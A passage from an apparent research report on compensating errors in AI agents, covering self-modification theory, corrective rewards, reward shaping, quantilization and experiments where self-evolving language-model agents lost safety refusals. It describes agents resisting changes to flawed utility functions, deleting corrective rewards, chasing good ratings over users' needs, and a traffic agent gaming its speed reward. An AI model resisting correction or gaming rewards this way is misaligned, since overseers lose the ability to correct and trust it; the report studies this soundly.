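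In another example, from Everitt and colleagues, an agent with a wrong picture of the world may never try the action that would correct it, so designers often make it act at random now and then. The random actions compensate for a flaw in its beliefs, but they usually lower the utility it expects, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop taking them. For a similar reason, an agent meant to keep learning its values from people may make itself stop.

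The table applies this to the server agent. In the first row, which reverses the original example, the agent's forecasts are too pessimistic, and the designer compensates by having it count harm at a third of its full weight.

| Offset | Would a realistic agent edit it out? | Would learning undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Values: harm counted at a third | No | No, even if the agent's forecasts improve |
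| Beliefs: odds divided by three | No | Yes, if the agent compares forecasts with results |
| Decision rule: a discount rate other than the correct one | No | No |
| Decision rule: a required margin, or random exploration | Yes | Only if training continues on the flawed reward |

In the second row, the agent would reject a correction to its divided odds if someone offered it as an edit, but would arrive at the same correction by itself after reading the records of past patches. It has no reason to edit the odds directly, and it also has no reason to avoid the records. An agent that maximises expected utility never expects free information to be harmful, since at worst it can ignore the information.

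An offset in the values has the opposite problem, because it can last too long. In the first row, once the agent has used the records to correct its forecasts, it takes the same excessive risks as the original server agent without an offset. The designer now wants it to count harm in full again, but the agent has a reason to resist, because it would then turn down patches that are worth installing by its present values. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that a realistic agent will oppose attempts to change its first utility function if that function is wrong. A designer should therefore want an offset that can disappear along with the flaw, if the flaw may be temporary.

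An offset in the values avoids this problem if the weights described earlier exactly correct the agent's starting beliefs. The agent then gives every policy the same score as a sound agent would. An edit is a choice of policy, so the agent also ranks edits as a sound agent would, and the theorem about realistic agents holds by the designer's standard as well as the agent's own. This extends the result of Everitt and colleagues, who do not discuss offsets, and it requires the weights to cover everything an edit could affect. Weights worked out only for installing patches would give no assurance about an agent deciding whether to copy itself to another server. The weights must also stay within fixed limits as the agent's history grows, because the model keeps utility between 0 and 1.

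### Deleting a corrective reward

The corrective reward cancels what an agent stands to gain from a coming change of goals, but this offset in the agent's values may not last. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that it isn't stable, because an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting it. Everitt and colleagues' distinctions, applied to the concert robot, suggest that this depends on when the robot deletes the reward and how it judges the deletion.

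If the robot deletes the correction at the changeover, after handing out the last wristband, its work at the bar will be the same either way, so the remark holds. But if it deletes the correction while it is still at the door, its successor will give everyone a wristband to sell more drinks. A realistic robot judges the deletion by its present score, in which the correction still cancels the earnings from the bar. Only the average fine changes, rising from 1/300 of a point per person to 1/200, so the robot has a slight reason to keep the correction. A hedonistic robot would delete it at once, because its successor would expect to earn nearly a full point per person.

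Even a realistic robot has no incentive to make sure it will do well at the bar. If it edited itself at the door so that it would later serve drinks badly, the correction would make up the loss. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount that the agent expects to earn under its new goal, so that it keeps a small share, ε, of those earnings. They expect this to make the correction more stable and think the agent will probably still behave as intended.

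At the concert, ε would have to be very small. Giving a wristband to someone who looks too young adds 1/300 to the robot's expected fines and 0.99 to its expected earnings at the bar. If the robot keeps more than 1/297 (about a third of 1%) of those earnings, it will go back to giving wristbands to everyone. A smaller share avoids this but gives the robot less reason to preserve the arrangement.

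### Agents with imperfections

The theorem about realistic agents assumes that they choose perfectly. Tětek and colleagues kept the same model and asked how much an agent could lose through each of four flaws. They assumed that the agent can edit itself without limit, that nobody can correct it, and that each flaw stays below a fixed size. They looked for the worst case, so a typical agent may do much better.

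The proof that the loss from imperfect choice, unlike the others, can grow over time is short. Suppose an agent's choices can cost it at most ε, as valued at the start. A loss of δ that begins at step t is worth only γᵗ⁻¹·δ at the start, so the agent may let it happen as long as

δ ≤ ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

The right-hand side grows exponentially with t until δ reaches 1/(1 − γ), the most reward the agent could still get. Tětek and colleagues show that this can happen by constructing a series of policies, each of which hands over to the next. They all act perfectly up to a certain step and as badly as possible from then on. The first policy still counts as nearly perfect because discounting gives very little weight to losses that far in the future.

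The table gives their bounds, with figures for a discount factor of 0.99, at which the most utility an agent can get from any point onwards is 100. For the first three flaws, ε is 0.01. An agent with wrong values therefore misjudges each step's utility by up to 0.01, and an agent with wrong beliefs gives any event at the next step a probability that is off by up to one percentage point.

| Flaw | Most the agent can lose | Example |
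|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choice, after t steps | ε/γᵗ⁻¹, up to 1/(1 − γ) | 0.01 at first, 1 by about step 460, all 100 by about step 920 |
| Wrong values | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2 |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 99.5 |
| Discount factor γ below the correct γ* | about (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k = −1/log₂γ | 42, if γ is 0.98 and γ* is 0.99 |

A flaw may cause a large loss from the start even if that loss doesn't grow. An agent with slightly wrong beliefs can lose almost everything, because small errors compound at every step it looks ahead. Tětek and colleagues proved that the bound on this loss is at most twice the true worst case. Their result means only that self-modification doesn't make the loss worse, because an agent that chooses perfectly won't make an edit that is bad according to its nearly correct knowledge.

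The bound for an agent with all four flaws is the sum of the four separate bounds. The proof starts with a perfect agent, introduces one flaw at a time, and counts each change in performance as a loss, even when a second flaw undoes the first. The server agent that counts harm at a third and also divides its odds by three makes no wrong choices about patches, but it has the same bound as an agent whose errors make each other worse. The bound is correct for both agents, but a designer can't use it to determine whether two errors cancel, or whether they will go on cancelling.

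If the two errors are in the agent's values and beliefs, and it chooses perfectly, self-modification can't make either error grow. If one of the errors is a rule such as the required margin, the agent chooses imperfectly by its own score, and this is the only flaw for which the loss it causes can grow. Such an agent may also repair itself. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent within ε of perfect choice can't gain more than ε by its own score from editing itself, but this doesn't limit how much the designer loses when, for example, the server agent deletes its margin.

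They also observe that changing an agent's discount factor can sometimes improve the guarantee by offsetting one flaw with another. An agent with the wrong beliefs in the table and the correct discount factor of 0.99 can lose up to 99.5 points. With a factor of 0.98, it can lose about 33 points through its beliefs and 42 through its discounting, or 75 in all. The lower factor makes it look less far ahead, so its forecasting errors have less time to compound. The guarantee covers only the worst case, so a particular agent might still do better with the correct factor.

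### Experiments on agents that change themselves

Researchers have begun to test agents that revise their own weights, memory, tools or instructions. These agents are language models, which do not calculate the expected utility of each edit, so the theorems are at best a rough guide to their behaviour. Most of the experiments test whether the agents still behave safely after the revisions.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, ran the widest range of tests. In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that had worked. When given those notes, the agent refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4%, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed. A designer relying on the model's refusals to offset a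 flaw elsewhere would have lost nearly half of them because of notes about programming.

Training the weights had similar effects. Shao and colleagues tested models that had learned by setting themselves coding problems and solving them, and all had become less safe. They also ran this kind of training themselves on two models for 200 steps, and the models' safety scores drifted downwards. An agent that operates a computer stopped avoiding phishing websites after it trained itself on increasingly difficult tasks. Agents that wrote their own tools produced and reused ones with possible security holes in more than 76% of cases.

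Another of their experiments resembles suboptimality alignment. They gave seven leading models a memory of past cases, with the feedback each action had received, and then a new case from sales, customer service, medicine or finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had earned good feedback over what the customer or the business needed. One service agent offered refunds that nobody had asked for. An agent that cares about ratings will behave properly until it learns that refunds raise them, much as the robot cleans until it learns where dirt goes. But Shao and colleagues did not show that the models cared about ratings beforehand, and the models may have picked up the goal, as well as the means, from the memory.

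*Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) similarly reports that agents that started out aligned moved towards unaligned strategies when rule-breaking was repeatedly rewarded, and that bad strategies spread from one agent to another. Alignment training by reinforcement learning gave only limited protection.

A small experiment in *Layered Mutability* (2026) bears more directly on what happens when someone restores one part of an agent but not another. The author gave GPT-4.1 mini a description of itself as careful and open about uncertainty, then replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers. Under the second description, the agent built up a memory of users who rewarded speed and confidence. The author then restored the first description but kept the memory, and some of the change in behaviour remained. If a designer removes an offset from an agent's instructions, its effects may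 likewise persist in the agent's memory.

Two other studies are relevant to whether models protect their values. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before each conversation. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty prompt, and the model could draft a new version, test it in conversations, and adopt it or declare that it had finished. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to stop in every run, but GPT-4o did so in only 11%, and one of its runs continued to a 101st version. Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in all six models' prompts and lasted through the revisions, though the wording kept changing. Stroganov measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. Because the prompts started empty, they contained no offset for a model to keep or delete.

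*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on descriptions of themselves. Some of the models then rejected changes to themselves more often than before, even when the description mentioned no goals or preferences. An agent might therefore protect a compensating error for reasons unrelated to its values. However, the models were answering hypothetical questions and could not actually change anything.

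None of these experiments began with two flaws known to cancel each other, so they tested the loss of alignment in general rather than the loss of an offset. Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) come closest in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*. They had Claude Opus 5 improve a program over 15 sessions of up to half an hour each, and it read a short statement of values at the start of each session. The "openness" statement told it to "prefer the bold transformation" to a safe small change, while the "conservation" statement told it to favour proven methods. On one task, a programming-contest problem about drawing a polygon, they also let the agent rewrite its statement as it worked. The table gives the average score over ten runs on test cases the agent never saw.

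| Starting statement | Agent could not edit it | Agent could edit it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |

When the agent could not edit its statement, openness raised the score by about 21,700 points compared with having no values. When it could, the advantage shrank to about 4,900 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The harm from conservation also shrank, from about 38,700 points to 15,500. Self-editing removed more than three quarters of the benefit of openness and more than half of the harm from conservation.

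Liang and colleagues call these statements values, but in this report's terms they are closer to a decision rule, because they tell the agent how to raise its score. An agent that cares about the score has no reason to protect such advice for its own sake. An agent that chose perfectly would still have kept the openness statement, because it helped. These agents edited it and did worse, so the theorem about realistic agents did not apply to them.

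If Claude Opus 5 is habitually too cautious for this kind of problem, the openness statement offset that caution, and the agents gradually removed most of that correction. Liang and colleagues did not measure whether the model is too cautious. A direct test would first measure how cautious it is without instructions, then find a statement that just cancels the excess, and then let the agent edit that statement. The test would also need a second task, because the revised statements grew to several times their original length and included many details of the polygon problem, and nobody checked whether they would help or harm an agent working on anything else.

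## Reinforcement-learning experiments with deliberately altered rewards

Reinforcement-learning researchers have taken agents with a known flaw, either bad planning or a poor model of their world, and changed their rewards in known ways to compensate. Most of this work dates from 1998 to 2018, and most of the agents act in worlds of a few squares. These agents are primitive by present standards, but in such small worlds researchers can often work out the ideal behaviour and measure how much of the flaw an altered reward offsets.

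In nearly all these experiments, the designers know exactly what they want and can score it. The flaw is in the agent's beliefs or decision rule, and the agent's values compensate for it. The usual worry in AI safety is the reverse, that the values are flawed and the beliefs or decision rule compensate. The experiments are relevant to that worry only because they show how a compensating error behaves when something else changes.

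### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. To help it learn, they gave it a small bonus for riding in the right direction. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, recounts that when they did not also penalise riding in the wrong direction, the agent went in circles. It could collect the bonus on the half of each circle that led towards the goal, and it received no penalty on the other half.

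Extra rewards that guide a learner in this way go by the name of *reward shaping*. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which additions are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

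where γ is the agent's discount factor. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The additions, discounted to the start, come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each bracket adds a term that the next one subtracts, starting with γΦ(s₁) and then γ²Φ(s₂). Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent cannot change where it started. Every policy therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. For example, a cyclist who rides in a circle loses as much reward riding away from the goal as he gained riding toward it.

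Shaping of this kind can still speed up learning. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a large class of learning agents, it has exactly the same effect as changing their initial estimates of how good each state is. This is another case where changing an agent's values can substitute for changing its beliefs, in this case its starting beliefs. The effect fades as the agent learns more.

If an agent looks only H steps ahead, however, its sum stops early and the added rewards come to γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀), where s_H is the last state it can foresee. The first term serves as an estimate of everything beyond the agent's horizon. If the designer sets Φ(s) to the reward that an ideal agent would collect from s onwards, the estimate is right, and an agent that looks one step ahead chooses as well as one that looks ahead for ever. The added rewards then exactly offset the short horizon, and the offset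 stays exact if someone lengthens the horizon, provided that the agent calculates correctly. But to set Φ this way, the designer must know the ideal value of every state, which means having already solved the problem the agent was meant to solve.

### Rewards that change what a limited agent does

Shaping theory assumes that the agent will eventually behave as an ideal agent would. If it never can, the designer may prefer a reward that permanently changes its behaviour. The penalty that keeps a language model near a reference policy during training is also meant to change the model's final behaviour. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) let the agent's internal reward differ from the designer's. The designer then looks for the internal reward that leads this particular agent to the highest score on the designer's reward. Sorg calls this the optimal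 reward problem.

The main test uses a bird in a three-by-three grid. Walls divide the grid into three dead-end corridors, and a worm lies at the end of one of them. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer judges the bird only by how many worms it eats. The bird learns how its moves work and sees where the worm is, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and from the worst position it must plan 8 steps ahead to foresee a meal. If it plans fewer, it often foresees no reward from any move, so it picks one at random.

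The altered reward adds a bonus for actions the bird has not taken recently in its current state. If it last took an action in that state c steps ago, the bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/c, which is zero when c is 1 and approaches 1 as c grows. With this bonus, a bird that cannot foresee a worm searches the corridors systematically until it comes within range of one.

Sorg and colleagues tried planning depths from 0 to 9 and searched for the best mix of worm reward and bonus at each. At depth 0 the bird doesn't plan, so no reward can affect its moves. From depth 8 it behaves ideally with the designer's own reward, so no alteration can improve on that. At the depths in between, the altered reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two more steps of planning.

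They conjectured that this holds generally, and that altered rewards help less as designers lift an agent's limits. For an agent with no limits, this is true almost by definition, since an agent that maximises the designer's reward perfectly leaves nothing to improve. How much altered rewards help agents with fewer limits, but still some, is an empirical question, and the bird is one example.

### A bird without a memory

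In a second experiment, the same bonus offset a flaw in the bird's beliefs. The bird could plan without limit but could see the worm only when standing on it. It kept no record of where it had already looked, and learned only how often worms had turned up at the end of each corridor. The table gives the average number of worms per step and the corresponding total for a trial of 200,000 steps.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
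|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Altered reward | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

With the designer's reward, the bird did far worse than one that moved at random. It tended to keep exploring the same spot because its beliefs included no record of having just looked there. With the altered reward, it achieved about 65% of what the bird with a memory did, although its beliefs about the worm's location were as bad as before.

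The altered reward compensated for the bird's limited beliefs by including a memory. To calculate the bonus, some part of the system must record when the bird last took each action in each place, which is roughly the information its beliefs lacked. Sorg acknowledges that his experiments ignore the computation needed to calculate the reward, and that a reward depending on a long history could need a lot of storage. In a case like this one, it might be simpler to give the bird the memory directly.

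### When the best reward reverses the designer's preferences

An altered reward may have to rank outcomes in the opposite order from the designer's own ranking. Sorg's clearest example is a six-by-six grid with worms in one corner and fish in another. The designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04. Eating worms is easy, because the agent only has to find them and stay there. To catch a fish, it must pick up a worm, carry it around some barriers without eating it, and use it as bait. The agent learns by trial and error, and Sorg varied the time it had from 1,000 to 50,000 steps.

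The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. If its life ends between then and step 25,000, it has too little time left to benefit from the skill. For lives of that length, the best reward made worms highly desirable and fish very unpleasant, so that the agent would not waste time learning to fish. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward made fish desirable and worms unpleasant, so that the agent would not eat its bait. Agents whose reward kept the designer's ranking did not switch to fishing until their lives were 40,000 steps long.

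Sorg also ran the agent with the reward tuned for 25,000 steps alongside the one tuned for 26,000. The first settled beside the worms and went on collecting at most 0.04 points a step. The second was behind at first, overtook it by about step 26,000, and kept gaining. Only the time available had changed. The offset that made the first agent averse to fish helped a slow learner with a short life, but lowered its score when the life was longer.

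### Improving the planner but keeping the reward

Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at every planning depth. They never took the reward tuned for a bird with a short planning horizon and tested it with a longer horizon. That case matters most for component replacement, and its outcome can be partly worked out.

The effect of the bonus depends on its size. Suppose a worm is worth 1, the direct route to it takes 4 steps over familiar ground, and a roundabout route takes 8 steps over ground the bird has not visited lately. If each unfamiliar step earns a bonus of 0.2, the direct route earns 1/4 = 0.25 per step and the roundabout route earns 1/8 + 0.2 = 0.325. A far-sighted bird would take the roundabout route and eat half as many worms as it could. With a bonus of 0.001, it would take the direct route. A short-sighted bird with no worm in range has no other reward to guide it, so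 even a bonus of 0.001 would determine what it does. A designer who expects the planner to improve should therefore use the smallest bonus that still works.

That advice fails for the bird without a memory. Its beliefs were wrong rather than merely uninformative about where to go, because they predicted worms in places it had just searched, and the bonus had to be large enough to outweigh them. The best weights were 0.989 for the bonus and only 0.147 for eating. If someone then repaired the bird's beliefs but left its reward alone, a six-step route whose moves it last made 20 steps ago would earn about 0.30 more in bonuses than one whose moves it last made 10 steps ago, which is about twice the reward for eating a worm. The repaired bird would know where the worms were but might often pass them up to collect bonuses.

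Three further results come close to a direct test. In one, Sorg tried the ideal potentials described earlier in small mazes with eight pits, where the planner estimated each action's consequences from two random samples. Planners using the designer's reward alone did better when they looked further ahead. With the ideal potentials added, a planner that looked one step ahead did better than one that looked three. Another common planning method, which samples whole sequences of moves, showed the same trend between 5 and 15 steps. The potentials correct only for what lies beyond the horizon. A longer search adds errors inside the horizon, partly because a planner that picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. The potentials therefore offset the limited horizon exactly only if the planner makes no such errors.

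In the second, more encouraging experiment, Sorg, Singh and Lewis also altered the reward of an agent that learns to swing up a two-jointed robot arm. The designer wanted the arm's tip above a line as soon as possible, and the agent did better when it was also rewarded for the tip's height. The researchers varied how finely the agent could distinguish the arm's positions. The best reward was about the same at every setting, although it didn't help at the coarsest. Someone who refined that agent's perception could therefore have kept the same reward.

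The last and by far the largest problem in this group is Othello, which has about 10²⁸ positions. Sorg had programs play a fixed opponent, some using rewards in the form of potentials and others using unrestricted rewards. The unrestricted rewards did no better than potentials when the programs looked 2 moves ahead, did better at 16, and had no clear advantage over the best potentials at 32. So even the kind of alteration worth making depended on how far ahead the programs searched.

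### Adjusting the reward as the agent runs

If the right offset depends on the other components, a designer can keep adjusting it. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis describe a way to do this during a single agent's lifetime. At each step, the agent plans with its current internal reward and acts. The method then slightly adjusts the weights in that reward in the direction that seems likely to raise the designer's score.

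They also proved that a suitable reward can offset any error at all in an agent's model of the world, at least for agents that choose at random with probabilities that favour higher-scoring actions. Let C(o, a) be the score that the designer wants action a to receive when the agent observes o, and let T(o′ | o, a) be the probability, according to the agent's possibly mistaken model, that it will observe o′ next. The reward that does it is

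R(o, a) = C(o, a) − γ Σ T(o′ | o, a)·max C(o′, a′),

where the sum runs over every o′ and the maximum over every next action a′. The subtracted part is what the agent expects from the future. When the agent plans, it adds the same quantity back, and C is left.

The formula for the reward uses the mistaken model T, so the reward is right only for that model. Suppose one corridor leads to 8 points and another to 7, but the agent's map puts the first at 10. Ignoring discounting, the formula deducts 2 points for entering the first corridor, so the agent values it at 8 and rightly takes it. If someone corrects the map but leaves the deduction, the agent values the first corridor at 6 and takes the second, which is worse.

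In one experiment, the bird had a map without any walls and could not correct it. Its reward had a separate adjustable entry for each of 324 combinations of observation and action. With this reward, birds at every reported planning depth eventually reached the best possible score, but they took more than ten times as long as birds with a correct map, and those that planned furthest were the slowest. A bird that ignored its map learned fastest of all, so although some reward could fully offset the map's errors, finding it was harder than doing without the map.

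The method also requires the designer's score after every action, which is easy to supply when the designer is counting worms. People could not use the method to keep an offset up to date where they cannot score an AI's behaviour reliably.

### A bonus that disappears with the flaw

Sorg's thesis describes an offset that needs no adjusting because it shrinks as the flaw shrinks. The agent updates its beliefs correctly from experience, but when it plans, it ignores that it will learn more later, so it has no reason to explore. Planning that accounts for future learning usually takes too much computation to be practical. Sorg gives the agent a bonus for trying actions whose effects it is unsure of, in proportion to the standard deviation of its beliefs about those effects. As the agent learns what an action does, the bonus falls to zero. Sorg proved that with suitable weights such an agent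 will, with high probability, act almost ideally on all but a limited number of steps.

Sorg tested agents on Hunt the Wumpus, an old computer game. An agent with one arrow walks through a dark cave of sixteen squares that contains a hidden beast and hidden pits. It can smell the beast and feel a draught from a pit when they are on the next square. It gains 1 point for killing the beast, loses 0.01 for each step, and has only one life. Sorg gave every agent the same correct starting beliefs about how such caves are laid out.

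| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.266 |
| Bonus based on the agent's uncertainty | 0.508 |
| Bonus based on how seldom it has tried an action (two versions) | 0.293 and 0.291 |
| Optimistic beliefs | 0.183 |

The last row shows an offset for the same flaw, made in the agent's beliefs. The agent imagines several caves consistent with what it knows and plans as if it could choose which one is real. In many games this optimism makes an agent explore. Here it made the agent turn and shoot on its first move, because the beast was in the line of fire in one of the imagined caves. An agent that builds an arm to press the shutdown button when a coin lands tails is making the same mistake.

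When the bonus for seldom-tried actions had a large weight, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions that taught it nothing, such as turning round on the spot, much as the bicycle had gone in circles. The bonus based on uncertainty worked over a wide range of weights, although the agent sometimes went on locating pits after it knew where the beast was, and the weights that worked best were much smaller than those the theorem requires. Of the alterations described here, this bonus comes closest to an offset that a designer could leave in place without further attention.

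### Looking less far ahead when the map is poor

A designer can also compensate for an agent's poor beliefs by changing its decision rule so that it plans less. Sorg and colleagues saw why this might be needed when they retested the bird that could not see the worm. When the reward was left unaltered, birds that planned did worse than birds that did not, because planning made them rely more on a bad model.

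In 2015, Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis studied this offset in an agent that estimates how its world works from limited data and then plans with the estimate. They found that the agent can do better, as measured by the designer's own discount factor, if it plans with a lower one. They also found that the best factor to plan with rises as the agent gets more data. They compared the problem to overfitting in statistics, where a model flexible enough to fit the noise in a small sample predicts badly.

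An example with invented numbers shows how short-sightedness can compensate for inaccurate estimates. Suppose ten distant routes are each worth 5 points, but the agent's estimates of them are off by up to 2 points. A nearby prize is worth 6, and the agent knows it. At least one of the ten estimates will probably be above 6, so a far-sighted agent will choose a route that is worth only 5, while an agent that ignores distant rewards will take the 6. Now suppose more data reduces the errors to at most half a point. No route worth 5 can then look better than the prize, so the far-sighted agent also takes the 6, and ignoring distant rewards no longer helps. If one of the distant routes is worth 9, the short-sighted agent will miss it however accurate its estimates become.

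Tětek and colleagues' bounds for agents with slightly wrong beliefs supported the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues add that the offset has to shrink as the beliefs improve, which matters for maintenance.

Discounting can also offset a limit on planning. Sorg's designer cared only about the long-run number of worms and did not discount, but the birds used a discount factor of 0.99. Suppose a bird plans five steps ahead and sees a worm that it can eat in three. Without discounting, setting off now is no better than waiting two steps, since the bird eats one worm within five steps either way. A bird that replans at each step could therefore keep putting the trip off. With slight discounting, eating the worm sooner is worth more, so the bird sets off at once.

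### Equivalent rewards that come apart

An altered reward can have the same best policy as the designer's reward in one world but not in another. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) classifies the changes to a reward that leave the best policy the same. Two of these changes show what the equivalence depends on.

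Potential-based shaping depends on the discount factor. Suppose a designer shapes a reward for an agent with γ = 0.9, giving a pier a potential of 10 and everywhere else 0. An agent that walks onto the pier receives 0.9 × 10 = 9, and for every step it stays there it receives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1. Discounted at 0.9, those losses add up to 9, so going to the pier and staying is worth 0, which is correct because the pier itself is worth nothing. If someone changes the agent's discount factor to 0.5 without changing the shaping, the losses add up to only 1. The pier then seems to be worth 8, and the agent may go there instead of doing its job. At 0.99 the losses add up to 99, and the agent will avoid the pier even when its job is there.

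One compensating adjustment can therefore undermine another. Jiang and colleagues recommend lowering the discount factor when an agent plans with an inaccurate model of its environment. Shaping rewards that were harmless under the old discount factor can then draw the agent away from its intended task, unless the engineer recalculates them with the new one.

The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, depends on how likely an action is to lead to each possible next state, S′. Suppose pulling a lever opens door A or door B with equal probability, and the designer values either result at 4. A reward of 8 for door A and 0 for door B has the same average, so no agent that maximises expected reward will behave differently under it, whatever its discount factor. If the lever wears until it opens door A 90% of the time, pulling it is still worth 4 to the designer, but the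 expected altered reward rises to 7.2. An agent with a safe alternative worth 5 will now pull the lever, even though the designer would prefer the alternative. Results that never occur can be given any reward, such as 1,000 for walking through a wall, but that reward could change the agent's behaviour if someone later puts a door in the wall.

Potential-based shaping, by contrast, preserves the best policy under any dynamics for an agent with no limit on its planning. If a designer uses ideal potentials to help a short-sighted agent and the environment then changes, the agent will act on out-of-date values, because the potentials describe the old environment.

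### Rewards learned from behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an algorithm infers the reward a person is pursuing from their behaviour. Different rewards can fit the same behaviour, so the algorithm may produce one that nobody would write deliberately, such as a reward of 1,000 for walking through a wall.

The algorithm also has to assume a decision rule for the person. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms assume people choose almost perfectly and discount at a constant rate, whereas people are often averse to risk and seem to discount differently. Suppose a person turns down good gambles out of caution, but the algorithm assumes that she maximises her average reward. It can reproduce her choices only by inferring that she cares less about the prizes, or more about the losses,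 than she does. The inferred values and the assumed decision rule are then both wrong, but their errors cancel in the situations the algorithm has seen. This offset is accidental, and a better planner using the same inferred values would keep the error in the values without the error that cancelled it.

This matters a good deal if the aim is to find out what the person wants, though Skalse and Abate observe that it need not matter if the aim is only to imitate her. They mention two remedies from earlier research: observing the person in several environments, which rules out some of the competing rewards, and using a more accurate account of how people choose.

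In work released in 2017, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine tested whether inferred rewards still work in a changed setting. They inferred a reward from demonstrations, altered the setting, and trained a new agent on that reward. In one test they moved the opening in a maze to the other side. In the other they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot, so it had to walk differently. When the inferred reward could depend on both the agent's situation and its actions, it did not transfer, because it depended too heavily on which movements worked in the original setting. When they restricted the reward to the situation alone, the new agents learned the task in both tests.

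### Swapping altered rewards between two worlds

The rewards in those tests were meant to capture the designer's objective. Sorg, Singh and Lewis tried something closer to transferring an offset, in two more worlds with a bird and a worm. In the first, the shortest route passes through a dark room, and the bird cannot tell the room's two squares apart. When given the designer's reward, it keeps entering the room and coming out on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other. In the second world, a fan on the shortest route blows the bird away from the worm. The bird's model assumes that its movements are unrelated to the worm's location, so it tries to push through. In both worlds, the bird does better if it takes the longer route.

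The altered reward penalised the bird for being in places where its recent predictions had been wrong. It also gave the bird a small bonus for trying new things, so that it would learn to predict at all. Sorg and colleagues tuned the weights separately in each world, then swapped them between worlds. The figures are in worms per step.

| Reward | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| None (random moves) | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
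| Designer's reward | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Altered, tuned in the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Altered, tuned with the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best route that avoids the trap | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Swapping the rewards between the two worlds barely reduced performance. An agent using the reward tuned for the dark room earned 97% as much in the world with the fan as one using the reward tuned for that world. In the dark room, the two rewards worked equally well. A version with rounded weights also worked in both worlds.

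The offset carried over to the second bird because it penalized bad predictions wherever they occurred. A penalty for entering the middle of the grid would have corrected the first bird's behavior but not helped the second. The penalty for bad predictions would also shrink if someone repaired the bird's model, since a good model makes few such errors.

Sorg and colleagues call the result small and preliminary. Both worlds had the same agent, the same kind of trap, and a safe way around it. If the only way to the worm led through the dark room, the penalty might keep the bird from ever eating, while a bird using the designer's reward would sometimes blunder through.

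## Theory and experiments on limiting optimisation to offset a flawed objective

If an agent's reward is flawed, its designer can offset the flaw by changing the decision rule so that the agent searches less hard for a high score. Developers of language models typically do something like this when they train on human preferences.

### Why harder search does more damage

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a simulated highway where a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The designer wants short journeys for everyone but rewards high average speed. When humans drive, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. But a program trained on speed alone learned to block the on-ramps with its cars, so traffic on the highway moved freely while drivers on the ramps stood still. Measured by the designer's actual goal, the result was 25 times worse than ordinary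 human driving.

Part of the explanation is that the plans with the highest scores tend to have lucky errors, like the overrated distant routes described earlier. If a plan's true value and the random error in its score vary equally, a plan that scores 10 points above average is worth only 5 more on average. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that if the errors are independent of the value and well behaved, the true value still rises with the score, only more slowly. Harder search does harm only if the errors are worse at the extremes. For example, average speed is a bad measure when cars stop on an on-ramp, but human drivers hardly ever do that, so their driving wouldn't have shown the problem.

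### Quantilization

In a paper for a 2016 workshop, Jessica Taylor proposed an agent that picks at random among good actions instead of taking the best one. MIRI, the institute where Taylor worked, called this *quantilization* in its announcement, *New paper* (2015). The designer supplies a base distribution, such as the actions a trusted person might take, weighted by how likely that person is to take each. The agent ranks the actions by its flawed score, keeps the best fraction q, and draws one at random in proportion to the base probabilities. It imitates the person when q is 1, and as q approaches 0 it takes the highest-scoring action that the person might ever take.

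The appeal of the method is a bound on harm. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the agent keeps had a total probability of q, so their probabilities must grow by a factor of 1/q to add up to 1 again, and the others drop to zero. (An action on the borderline may grow by less.) Hence

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action.

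If c(a) is the harm that the score leaves out, and c is never negative, then

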